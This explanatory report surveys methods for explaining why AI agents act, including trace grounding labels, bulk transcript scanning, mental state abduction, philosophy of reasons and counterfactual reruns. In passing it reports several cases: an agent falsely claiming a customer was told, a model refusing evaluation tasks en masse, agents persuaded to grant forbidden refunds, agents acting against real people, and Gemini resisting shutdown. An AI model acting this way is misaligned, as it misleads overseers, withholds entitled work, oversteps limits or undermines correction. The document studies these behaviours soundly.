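1. Convert the trace to a standard sequence of steps. Each step has an action and its observations, which are of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response.
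2. Split the user's goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately.
3. Have a language model read each step and propose which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had for them. The model must cite part of the trace for each proposal.
4. Check the citations and discard any that fail.
5. Compare behaviour with evidence, give each requirement a label, and note what has changed since the previous step. An ordinary program does this by fixed rules.
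6. Have a language model write an explanation of each step and a short summary.

For each requirement r after step t, the method records three values, each either 1 or 0:

- The behavioural commitment, β, is 1 if the agent's next action indicates that it treats r as settled.
- Internal evidence, ε_int, is 1 if something the agent produced supports r, such as a reflection or the input it gave to a tool.
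- External evidence, ε_ext, is 1 if something the environment returned supports r, such as a tool's output.

Three values with two possibilities each give eight configurations:

| β | ε_int | ε_ext | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence |
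| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition |

Vineis and colleagues treat the first four as cases in which behaviour matches the evidence and the last four as mismatches. "Self grounded" can mean only that the agent wrote something down and then acted on it. An agent whose behaviour is labelled "ungrounded" may still have had a reason for it. For example, an agent that names the capital of France without looking it up would get this label, although it probably learned the answer in training. The researchers acknowledge that a mismatch does not show that the agent's knowledge is wrong.

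The citation checks allow a value to be 1 only if it has a citation. The citation for a commitment must point to the agent's next action or to the user's goal. The citation for evidence must point to an observation that exists in the trace and has the right origin. The model therefore cannot cite a search result that the agent never received, or count the agent's own reflection as external evidence.

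These checks alone would accept the weather report as evidence for the price of a train ticket, because the report exists and came from a tool. An optional check also requires the cited text to entail the requirement. It is more useful but less certain, because it depends on a judgement about meaning.

A model called the constrained narrator writes the final explanation. It works from the structured report, not the original trace, and may refer only to the requirements, actions, observations and values in that report. Vineis and colleagues say that this keeps every statement grounded in the trace, but their results suggest that the constraint can fail. When they gave the narrator reports from a different source, human raters judged 3 of its 31 narratives unfaithful to the report it had received.

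### The method applied to a delivery

Suppose the manager asks the shop's agent to get the lamp to a customer by Friday for under £40, and to tell the customer which day it will arrive. This gives three requirements, and the agent produces this trace:

| Step | Action | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up trains | Tool output: today's train arrives on Thursday |
| 2 | Look up the weather | Tool output: the coast road is flooded. Reflection: rail is safer and will cost about £30 |
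| 3 | Book the train | Tool output: booking confirmed, arrives Thursday, price £45 |
| 4 | Reply to the manager | Final response: the lamp will arrive on Thursday, and the customer knows |

The labels after each of the first three steps could be as follows, with the values in the order β, ε_int, ε_ext:

| Requirement | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by Friday | 0, 0, 1: missed external evidence | 1, 0, 1: externally grounded | 1, 0, 1: externally grounded |
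| Costs under £40 | 0, 0, 0: genuine gap | 1, 1, 0: self grounded | 1, 1, 0: self grounded |
| Customer knows the day | 0, 0, 0: genuine gap | 0, 0, 0: genuine gap | 1, 0, 0: ungrounded |

The best result is in the bottom right cell. The agent told the manager that the customer knew the arrival day, but the trace contains no message to the customer. The narrator can report this mismatch and cite the final response, and the manager can check it in a minute.

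The first label, "Missed external evidence", is less helpful. After step 1, the agent had evidence that the train would arrive in time, but it next looked up the weather instead of booking. The label makes this look like an oversight, when the agent may have been careful.

A more serious problem is that the method has no value for evidence against a requirement, so contrary evidence and absent evidence both count as 0. The confirmation at step 3 gives a price of £45, which breaks the price requirement. But unless the model reading the trace withdraws the earlier estimate of £30, the requirement keeps the label "self grounded", one of the labels for behaviour that matches the evidence.

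The flood has no row because the manager's request did not mention roads, so none of the requirements concerns them. The narrator can mention that the agent looked up the weather, but nothing in the structured report connects the weather to the choice of rail. The method can show whether the agent had support for treating its task as done, but the manager's original question, why the agent chose a train over a van, is largely outside its scope.

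### Scores against human annotation

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. Three agents attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and two of the three also attempted 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources. For comparison, the researchers prompted a language model to write the whole structured report at once, given the same traces, requirements and format. Both approaches used the same model, one of Google's lighter ones.

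For 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions, a human annotator built a structured report by hand. The researchers then calculated a fidelity score for each generated report:

score = annotated requirements that the generated report matches / all annotated requirements

Both counts include every step, so a requirement that appears at ten steps counts ten times. On average, the new method scored 0.816 and the directly prompted model scored 0.061.

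The second figure is so low largely because a requirement counts as matched only if everything about it at that step is right, including the commitment, the evidence, the citations, the label and the change since the previous step. Suppose each requirement has five details and a method gets each one right independently. With 57% accuracy on each detail, the method would score 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06, and with 96% accuracy it would score 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82. The real details are not independent, but the example shows that a method could score 0.061 while getting more than half of them right.

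The rule also favours the new method. The three values determine the label, and the new method uses a program to derive it. The prompted model had to work out the label itself, and it lost all credit for a requirement if it found the right evidence but chose the wrong label. The researchers did not test a prompted model that supplies the values and leaves the labels to a program, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reading the trace better.

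| Agent | New method | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and tool use) | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act (plans, acts, then reflects) | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL (traces from an existing dataset) | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The new method did worst on the TRAIL traces, which mainly contain the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to external tools. This fits the idea that a less detailed record limits what any method can extract, although the TRAIL agent also differed from the others in other ways. The score measures completeness more than soundness, because its formula does not penalize a report for including requirements that the annotator did not.

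Human raters also compared the final narratives with ones that a model wrote directly from the trace. Across 26 traces and four criteria, they rated the new method's narratives higher in 80 of 104 comparisons, equal in 23 and lower in one. They judged 73% of the direct narratives reasonably exhaustive, but in 46% of cases they disagreed outright that the narrative was faithful to the trace. So a model's direct summary of a long trace can seem thorough and still be wrong about what happened.

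Vineis and colleagues used another language model as a judge to rate more narratives than people could. They first compared its ratings with human ratings of 86 narratives. People rated 25 of these as leaving out essential information, and the judge missed 16 of the 25, including all seven that came directly from a trace. The researchers accept that the judge cannot replace people on this criterion.

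The judge was better at catching unfaithful narratives, finding 14 of the 16 that people had identified. A judge can find false statements by comparing each sentence with the source, but this doesn't reveal what the narrative omits. The reported percentages imply that the judge also rejected about 20 narratives that people had accepted as faithful. Only one of these came from the new method, partly because the judge compared every narrative with that method's own structured report instead of the trace. This gave an advantage to narratives written from the report.

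### Commitments inferred from the next action

The fidelity score measures how closely the method's results match a human annotator's reading of the trace under the same scheme. If the order of the tools had determined the lamp's booking, the method and the annotator could have agreed on every value and both missed the cause.

Another of the researchers' results shows that an explanation can be faithful to its source and still be incomplete. They gave the narrator the prompted model's structured reports, most of which scored zero. People judged 90% of the resulting narratives faithful to those reports, but only 48% exhaustive as explanations of what the agent had done. Similarly, a report can describe a trace accurately even when the trace does not contain what produced the action.

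The behavioural commitment is also weak as a reason because the method infers it from the next action. Suppose the manager asks why the agent booked the train after step 2, and the narrator answers that the agent considered the price settled. The only evidence for this is the booking, and the method would have inferred the same commitment if the agent had booked at random. Winikoff's definition has the same fault when it derives a preference from the option the agent took. A BDI agent's belief log avoids this fault because the agent added the belief about the lamp's weight at 9:01, four minutes before the booking.

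The commitment could help to explain the agent's later actions. If the booking shows that the agent considered the price settled, that might be why it did not react to the price of £45. This explanation would at least rest on evidence other than the behaviour it explains, and an investigator could test it by looking for later steps in which the agent checked the price.

The evidence values are less circular, since they depend on observations that came before the action. But the model that proposes them is also given the next action, and may select evidence that makes that action look sensible. Having the model list the evidence before it receives the next action would reduce this risk.

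Vineis and colleagues present their method as a way to explain what an agent did and why, but stress that it can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the trace. Judging by the results so far, it is much better suited to finding an agent's unsupported claims than to finding the reasons for its choices.

### Reading transcripts in bulk

Evaluators, who test what AI models can do, use traces on a larger scale and usually with a different aim, which is to check whether a test score means what it appears to mean. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Every task required the agent to find a hidden string of text. The researchers read a sample of transcripts, then used message counts, keyword searches and a language model that scanned for particular statements.

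They found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It called the tool for submitting answers about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to submit another refusal. In many cases the model had not tried to solve the tasks, but a reader who saw only its pass rate could have concluded that it was unable to solve them.

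This kind of explanation suits transcripts well, because the behaviour is frequent and appears in the text. The same study was much less able to explain individual actions, because the scanning model read one message at a time and did not receive tool calls or reasoning. The reason for an action may depend on several messages, such as an instruction at the start and a tool result much later. The researchers had first tried scanning whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. UK AISI leaves causal questions to future work, such as whether a certain behaviour caused a certain outcome.

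Analysts have to select passages from long transcripts. Wang and colleagues warn that if an analyst filters out a decisive passage too early, no later step can recover it. They also note that most methods for tracing failures infer the source from the log, and that this inference can identify plausible causes but cannot show that changing one of them would have changed the outcome.

Kirgis and colleagues show how accurate automated reading can be when the question is narrow. They studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle a simulated airline customer's requests while following a written policy. Their own review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the policy. On the full test, agents passed an average of 20.8% of tasks in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%. These averages imply that agents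 passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts, so the faults accounted for many of the failures.

The researchers also gave two language models a detailed procedure for finding such faults, together with the transcripts, the policy and the answer key:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
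| Amazon AGI's manual review | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks, but between a quarter and a third of their flags were wrong. Their high recall contrasts with the poor performance of Vineis and colleagues' judge on omissions. One likely reason is that the procedure specified exactly which kinds of fault to look for. The last row comes from an independent human review, which disagreed with Kirgis and colleagues about nine of the 50 tasks. The precision and recall figures use the researchers' own review as the ground truth, but people can reasonably disagree about what a transcript shows.

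The difficulty is greater when the label is a claim about reasons. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often customers persuaded agents to break the policy, for example by granting a forbidden refund. GPT-4 Turbo was persuaded about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar test scores. A model judge counted a case as persuasion if the customer pressed for something the policy forbade and the agent then provided it.

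This establishes the order of events but not the reason. An agent that had misread the policy, and would have granted the refund without any pressure, could also meet the definition. The researchers used only tasks in which the simulated customer was instructed to push, so pressure would normally have come before a violation whatever its cause. In their own guidelines, they advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. The rate is still a useful measure of how often agents break the policy under pressure, but the transcripts don't support calling every case persuasion.

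Evaluators can measure how reliably a scanner applies its definition. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes joint guidance with UK AISI for iteratively designing and validating scanners. This validation reduces labelling errors, but it cannot establish what an agent believed if the transcript leaves that open.

UK AISI encountered such a case in July 2026, when agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In one run, an agent proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project. UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading to establish what the agents had done. But UK AISI states in its technical paper, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that it is uncertain how far the model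 recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent could have sent the same commands whether it knew its targets were real or believed they were part of the exercise.

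## Why one log can fit several reasons

UK AISI could not tell whether its agent knew that the targets were real, because either belief could have led to the same commands. The same problem arises with much simpler agents, because an action depends on both a belief and a goal, and a different belief combined with a different goal can produce the same action.

### Two beliefs and two goals

Suppose the furniture shop's agent can send a lamp by train or by van, and one of the two is faster while the other is cheaper. The manager knows neither which of them the agent believed to be faster nor whether it wanted speed or a low price. An agent that acts sensibly on its belief and its goal would book as follows:

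| | Wants the fastest delivery | Wants the cheapest delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the train is faster but dearer | Train | Van |
| Believes the train is slower but cheaper | Van | Train |

A train booking rules out two of the four combinations of belief and goal. The remaining two differ in both, so either goal and either belief are still possible. A hundred more train bookings would not help if the agent had the same belief and goal each time.

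A record of the agent's beliefs would identify its reason. If the record shows that the agent believed the train was faster but more expensive, it must have wanted speed. A language-model agent's trace is weaker evidence of belief, because the model may have misread or ignored a price list it received.

New circumstances can also help, but only with a further assumption. Suppose the railway doubles its fares, which makes the train more expensive than the van, and the agent keeps booking trains. It may want speed, or it may want low prices and not have noticed the change. To conclude that the agent wants speed, the manager has to assume that the agent keeps its beliefs about fares up to date.

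### Inferring beliefs and goals from known plans

An investigator who knows the agent's plans can narrow the possibilities systematically. In *Mental State Abduction of BDI-Based Agents*, Sindlar, Dastani and colleagues (2008) consider an observer who knows every rule that could account for a BDI agent's actions but sees only the actions. Alelaimat and colleagues' miner, by contrast, has the belief log and does not need the rules.

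Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Sindlar, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *Programming Mental State Abduction*, illustrate it with wet grass. If rain and sprinklers each make grass wet, then wet grass supports two hypotheses, that it rained and that the sprinklers were on. Their definition excludes the hypothesis that both happened, because it assumes more than is needed to explain the wet grass.

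"It rained or the sprinklers were on" assumes even less and also accounts for the wet grass. The definition gives the two separate hypotheses only if they come from a fixed list that excludes such combinations, as the method's list does. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that one of the method's results is true.

The method takes four steps:

1. For each rule, note the goal, the condition on beliefs, and the plan.
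2. Work out every sequence of visible actions that the plan could produce. The plan's tests on beliefs are invisible, so leave them out.
3. Keep the rules that could have produced the observed actions.
4. Return the goal and the belief condition of each rule that remains.

If the observer has seen everything the agent has done so far, the observed actions must be the beginning of one of these sequences. Writing δ for the observed actions, γ for a goal, β for a belief condition and π for a plan, the result is

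msa(δ) = {(γ, β) : some rule has goal γ, condition β and a plan π that can produce a sequence starting with δ}

If an agent used the rule, it must have had both the goal and the belief. But having both doesn't mean it used the rule, because it may have been busy with another plan.

Sindlar and colleagues' example is a character in a life-simulation game, with two rules:

- Film rule. Goal: to have seen a film. Condition: it believes a film is showing. Steps: enter the mall, withdraw cash if it believes it has none, watch the film.
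- Book rule. Goal: to have a book. Condition: it believes there is a good book, or it does not believe a film is showing. Steps: enter the mall, withdraw cash if it believes it has none, buy the book.

When the character enters the mall, the method returns four possible mental states. The goal is the film in one and the book in the other three. There are three book states because the character could meet the book rule's condition by believing there is a good book, by not believing there is a film, or both. If the character then watches the film, only one state remains, and the observer also learns that the character believed it had cash, since it did not stop to withdraw any.

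Other second actions are less conclusive. If the character buys the book, its goal is clear, but all three versions of its beliefs remain possible. If it withdraws cash, both goals remain possible.

Missing observations make matters worse. The 2011 paper assumes complete observation, but the 2008 paper has three strategies for different assumptions about what the observer can perceive, including one way or another of allowing for gaps. A simple way to allow for them is to require only that the observed actions appear in the right order somewhere in a sequence. Applied to the same character, this gives:

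| Actions seen | Nothing was missed | Some actions may have been missed |
|---|---|---|
| Enter mall | Film or book, cash unknown | Film or book, cash unknown |
| Enter mall, withdraw cash | Film or book, believed it had no cash | Film or book, believed it had no cash |
| Enter mall, watch film | Film, believed it had cash | Film, cash unknown |
| Enter mall, buy book | Book, believed it had cash | Book, cash unknown |
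| Withdraw cash | No candidate | Film or book, believed it had no cash |

The empty result in the last row is useful because it shows that the record has a gap or the rules are wrong. The row above it is more dangerous because the observer can reach a definite but false explanation, with nothing in the record to reveal the error. If the character withdrew cash while nobody was watching, an observer who assumes the record is complete will conclude that the character believed it already had some.

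To be safe, an observer can assert only what all the candidate explanations have in common. When the character enters the mall and withdraws cash, they all include the belief that it had no cash. An explanation limited to that belief is sound but leaves out why the character went to the mall.

The method also assumes that the agent carries out one plan at a time. If the shop's agent is arranging two deliveries at once, its log could mix the steps of two plans, and no single plan would match. The rules may also not contain what the investigator wants to know. When the pilot agent idled the throttle, the method could identify the stop plan, but it would return the same belief as for the go plan.

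Under the shop's original rules, a train booking has one candidate explanation, that the depot was open and the item was light. This is correct, and the method finds it without a belief log. With the collection rule added, the same booking has a second candidate, that the road was flooded and the railway was collecting from shops. Sindlar and colleagues observe that an agent's own report of its goals or beliefs could serve as a further observation and rule out candidates, though this only helps if the report is true.

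### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Without the rules, the investigator also has to infer how the agent turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its way of pursuing them. They write about machines learning people's preferences, but the proof applies to any agent whose behaviour fits their model.

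They make the investigator's task as easy as possible. The investigator already knows the agent's policy, written π, which gives the action the agent takes in every situation. What remains is to split the policy into two parts. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy and represents all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, including those that come from false beliefs. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if

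p(R) = π

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So any goal fits the behaviour if the investigator accepts a suitable planner.

Suppose the shop's agent always books the cheaper transport. These are some of the compatible pairs:

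| Planner | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| Chooses what best serves its goal | Low costs |
| Chooses what worst serves its goal | High costs |
| Follows a fixed list of actions and ignores its goal | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the actions it does take |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the actions it does take |

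Most people would accept the first row and reject the others as far-fetched. A natural way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Their argument has four steps.

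First, any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Second, the last three pairs in the table need little more than the policy. For the planner that follows a fixed list (written p_π) and wants nothing, another short addition is enough:

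K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b

Combining the two gives K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every compatible pair, so no account of the agent, including the true one, can be much simpler than the account that gives it no preferences.

Third, reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. An agent that competently seeks low costs is about as simple as one that seeks high costs and always fails, so choosing the simpler explanation does not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

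Fourth, the account that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with evidence about human judgement. A reasonable account of a person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a reasonable account would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. In another study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

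This last step does not easily apply to a small BDI program, whose true goal and planner might be very simple. But the true account would still be only about as simple as the far-fetched ones, so we could not identify it by its simplicity.

The proof depends on how simplicity is measured. A programming language could have a one-character command for the correct account, which would make that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the short additions be short in the language used, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also assume a fixed policy that gives one action for each situation, but note that a situation can include the agent's whole history.

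The result holds even when the agent's whole policy is known, and a log rarely shows that much. Rerunning the agent with changed inputs can rule out accounts that predict different actions, but it can't distinguish the accounts in the table, because they all predict the same action in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own response is to add what they call normative assumptions, which concern what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes random mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions:

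P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

This assumption rules out the agent that seeks high costs and always fails, because that agent would choose the worst action every time. However, people make the same mistakes repeatedly, and under this assumption a repeated mistake looks like a preference. A customer who keeps forgetting to cancel a subscription would appear to want it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite other researchers who build particular biases into the planner, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate them together with the preferences. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data.

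People routinely infer one another's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. This seems right, but agreement between people does not guarantee that their assumptions fit a language model. If a manager and a colleague both think an agent booked a train to avoid the flood, they may simply be making the same assumption about an agent that does not work as they do.

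Evidence from outside the behaviour can also help narrow down the possible reasons. A BDI agent's program contains its planner, so the investigator does not need to infer the planner. A language-model agent's standing instructions may state a goal, but the investigator still has to establish that the model was pursuing it.

### Reasons as causes

Assumptions and extra evidence can shorten the list of candidates, but they don't explain what would make one candidate the true reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an answer in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". On his account, a reason combines a pro-attitude, such as a desire to do a certain kind of thing, with a belief that the action is of that kind. The reason the agent acted on is the one that caused the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons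 could not cause anything, and he was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant.

Davidson starts from the fact that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. Suppose the shop's language-model agent has been told to use rail for light items and has also read about the flood. Either would justify booking a train. If only the instruction led to the booking, the flood was not why the agent booked the train, even though it was a reason to do so. For Davidson, the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, his main argument is that there is no real alternative to this causal account.

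The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing debate over this, in which some philosophers hold that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible. That standard is too weak for the manager's purpose because, in the two-by-two example, wanting speed and believing the train was faster makes the booking intelligible, but so does wanting a low price and believing the train was cheaper.

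On Davidson's view, a test of soundness has to establish that the agent had the cited belief and goal, and that they caused the action. A log can support the first claim. Showing that the belief came before the action, even in every recorded run, is not enough to establish the second. Davidson's standard is therefore close to what this report calls faithfulness to the process.

But causation alone is not enough either, as Davidson himself pointed out in "Freedom to Act" (1973). He imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have given him a reason for it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

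Something similar could happen to a language-model agent. Suppose the shop's agent would normally call the van tool because that tool's description comes first. This time it reads the weather report and writes a long note that the coast road is flooded and rail would be safer. The note makes the context too long, so the scaffold deletes the oldest text, including the description of the van tool. The model then books a train because rail is the only tool still described in its context.

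The note about the flood caused the agent to book rail, and without the note it would have sent a van. The flood is also a sensible reason to prefer rail. An investigator who checked only these two points would accept the flood explanation, even though the flood was not the model's reason for booking rail.

Davidson's account therefore needs the reason to cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. This gap is serious because a test of soundness cannot check an unstated condition. The gap is easy to fill for a BDI agent. The belief must satisfy the context condition of the plan that produced the action, and the agent must adopt the plan because that condition was met. A language model has no such step. An investigator could at least require that the cited text influence the choice while both tools are available. This rule would exclude the case of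 the deleted description, but it may still allow other deviant cases.

### Beliefs as patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that there is always one true reason to find. People take what he calls the intentional stance towards a system when they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. The beliefs are patterns in what it does, and there need not be a separate object inside it for each one.

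Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid. Following the gliders often lets someone predict the grid with far less work than calculating every cell. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even if the description contains some errors.

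Two patterns can describe the same data about equally well. Suppose one investigator assumes that the shop's agent wants speed and correctly predicts 90 of its next 100 bookings. Another assumes that it wants low costs and also gets 90 right, but is wrong on different days. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact that makes one investigator right and the other wrong. If both predicted Tuesday's train, then the booking has two explanations, and neither is the only true one.

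Davidson also thought that interpretation leaves some matters open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the thesis that there will always be rival interpretations of what a speaker means, with no objective way to decide between them. But Davidson compared such rivals to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures. Dennett goes further, because the rival interpretations he allows can lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next.

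On Dennett's view, an explanation is sound if the beliefs and goals it cites belong to a brief interpretation that predicts the agent's behaviour well. An investigator can test this by forming the interpretation from half of a log and using it to predict the other half. The test rules out explanations whose interpretations predict badly, but two incompatible explanations can both pass. In that case, the investigator should report both.

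Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use policy graphs in a way that fits this approach well. They concede that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be entirely right formally, but defend it as practical. When none of the proposed desires accounts for some part of the agent's behaviour, the user proposes others. This improves the fit to the behaviour, but they don't claim that it finds a desire inside the agent.

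Dennett's view also faces the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because a preference for short descriptions may not distinguish between the rivals. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter standard, under which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern. This standard would count against attributing a belief to a language model if translating its internal activity into that belief required a long list of special cases.

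The shop's rules provide a strong objection to Dennett. One version has both the rail rule and the collection rule, and a second version can be made by reversing their order. The two versions do the same thing in all 16 possible situations because both rules have the same steps.

On a day when all four facts hold, however, the original version uses only its beliefs about the depot and the weight, while the reversed version uses only its beliefs about the flood and the collection service. The two versions can be distinguished by their programs, but not by any pattern in their behaviour.

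For these agents, the question of which beliefs led to the booking has a definite answer, and Davidson's view gives the right one in each case. Dennett could reply that the answer reflects how the programmer designed the agent and not what it believes, since both versions held all four beliefs, but the manager was asking what led to the booking.

The objection is weaker for a language-model agent, which has no list of rules that an investigator could read in order. Its internal activity caused the booking, but it is less clear that this activity divides into separate beliefs, one of which could have been the reason while another was not.

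## Changing the agent's context and rerunning it

An investigator who can't read an agent's reasons from its network may still be able to rerun the agent. To test whether the shop's agent booked a train because of the flood, the manager can restore the context window as it was just before the booking, remove the weather report, and rerun the model several times. If the agent books trains much less often without the report, the report was a cause of the booking.

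The test compares rates because the model's choice is partly random. If the agent calls the rail tool in 70% of runs with Tuesday's context, a single rerun without the weather report that ends with a van shows nothing, since 30% of reruns with the report would end that way too. The manager needs to estimate

effect = P(train | original context) − P(train | edited context)

Researchers can also use such experiments to score explanations, because anyone who knows why an agent acted should be able to predict what an edit will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing their prompts. They then had AI agents predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

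An edit can also help determine which of two candidate reasons explains an agent's behavior. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which models had resisted being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have resisted to preserve itself, or because unclear instructions led it to put finishing its task first. When the researchers added that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished, and they concluded that the model had misjudged its main goal.

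However, the result also fits a model that weakly prefers to stay on but gives more weight to a direct order. The edit added a strong reason to comply without removing the suspected reason to resist. A more direct test would remove the suspected motive, for example by having the shutdown apply to some other program. Investigators therefore need to list rival explanations before they choose their edits. *Model Incrimination*, which studies how to tell bad intent from causes such as confusion, makes generating hypotheses the first step of its procedure.

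### What a fair rerun must restore

A fair rerun changes only the item under test. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines the state to restore as everything the model had when it chose the action, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The model version and the settings that control randomness should match too. If the run continues past the action, the investigator also needs results for any tools the agent calls, which may include tools the original run never called. Shah uses simulated tools, which avoids side effects such as booking a real train on every rerun.

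Even a perfectly restored context may not reproduce the action. A hosted model's output can vary even with its randomness set to zero, because rounding differs slightly with the number of requests the computers process together. Some recent models do not accept that setting. Shah therefore reports how often reruns of the unedited context match the recorded action. If the shop's agent booked a train in only 10% of such reruns, either Tuesday's booking was an unlikely outcome or something is missing from the restored context.

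The investigator must also decide where to restart. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) argues against rerunning the whole task, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Its method keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits the context at that point, and compares several samples from the original and edited contexts. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly deletes one of ten retrieved documents, replays a search agent from that point, and attributes any later difference to the missing document alone. That inference is safe only if the agent is deterministic, because a random agent can behave differently in two replays of the same context.

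Keeping the earlier steps fixed also has a drawback, because they may repeat the information being removed. Suppose the agent read the weather report and then wrote that rail was safer because of the flood. If the manager deletes the report but keeps this note, the context still contains information about the flood.

Notes like this can strongly influence the model's action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the action that the reasoning had originally led to had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that the prompt had originally led to. A test that keeps the note could therefore miss most of the report's effect. To measure the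 whole effect, the manager has to restart the agent from a point before the note, so that the model writes new reasoning without the report.

### How many reruns are enough

The number of reruns depends mainly on the size of the change. Let p₁ be the rate of the action with the original context and p₂ the rate with the edited one. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed with each version is

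n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% threshold. If the agent books trains in 70% of runs with the weather report, the manager would need:

| Trains without the report | Change | Runs with each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 points | 21 |
| 50% | 20 points | 91 |
| 60% | 10 points | 354 |
| 65% | 5 points | 1,374 |
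| 69% | 1 point | 33,272 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With 100 runs of each version, a common number in this research, the manager could reliably detect a fall from 70% to about 51%, but would often miss a smaller one. Finding no effect in 20 runs is very weak evidence that the flood did not matter.

Rare actions require more reruns to study. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it never happens in 100 reruns, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing many passages also produces false alarms. Someone who tests 20 passages at the 5% threshold should expect one, even if none of the passages had any effect.

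### Scoring each part of the history

An investigator who can see the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text can avoid much of this sampling. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability the model gives to the action the agent actually took under different versions of the context.

They first divide the run into components, each of which is one observation or one thing the agent produced, such as a tool result, a retrieved memory or a passage of reasoning. They then reveal the components to the model one at a time. Writing a for the action and C₁, …, Cᵢ for the first i components, the score after component i is

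ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

and the component's gain is

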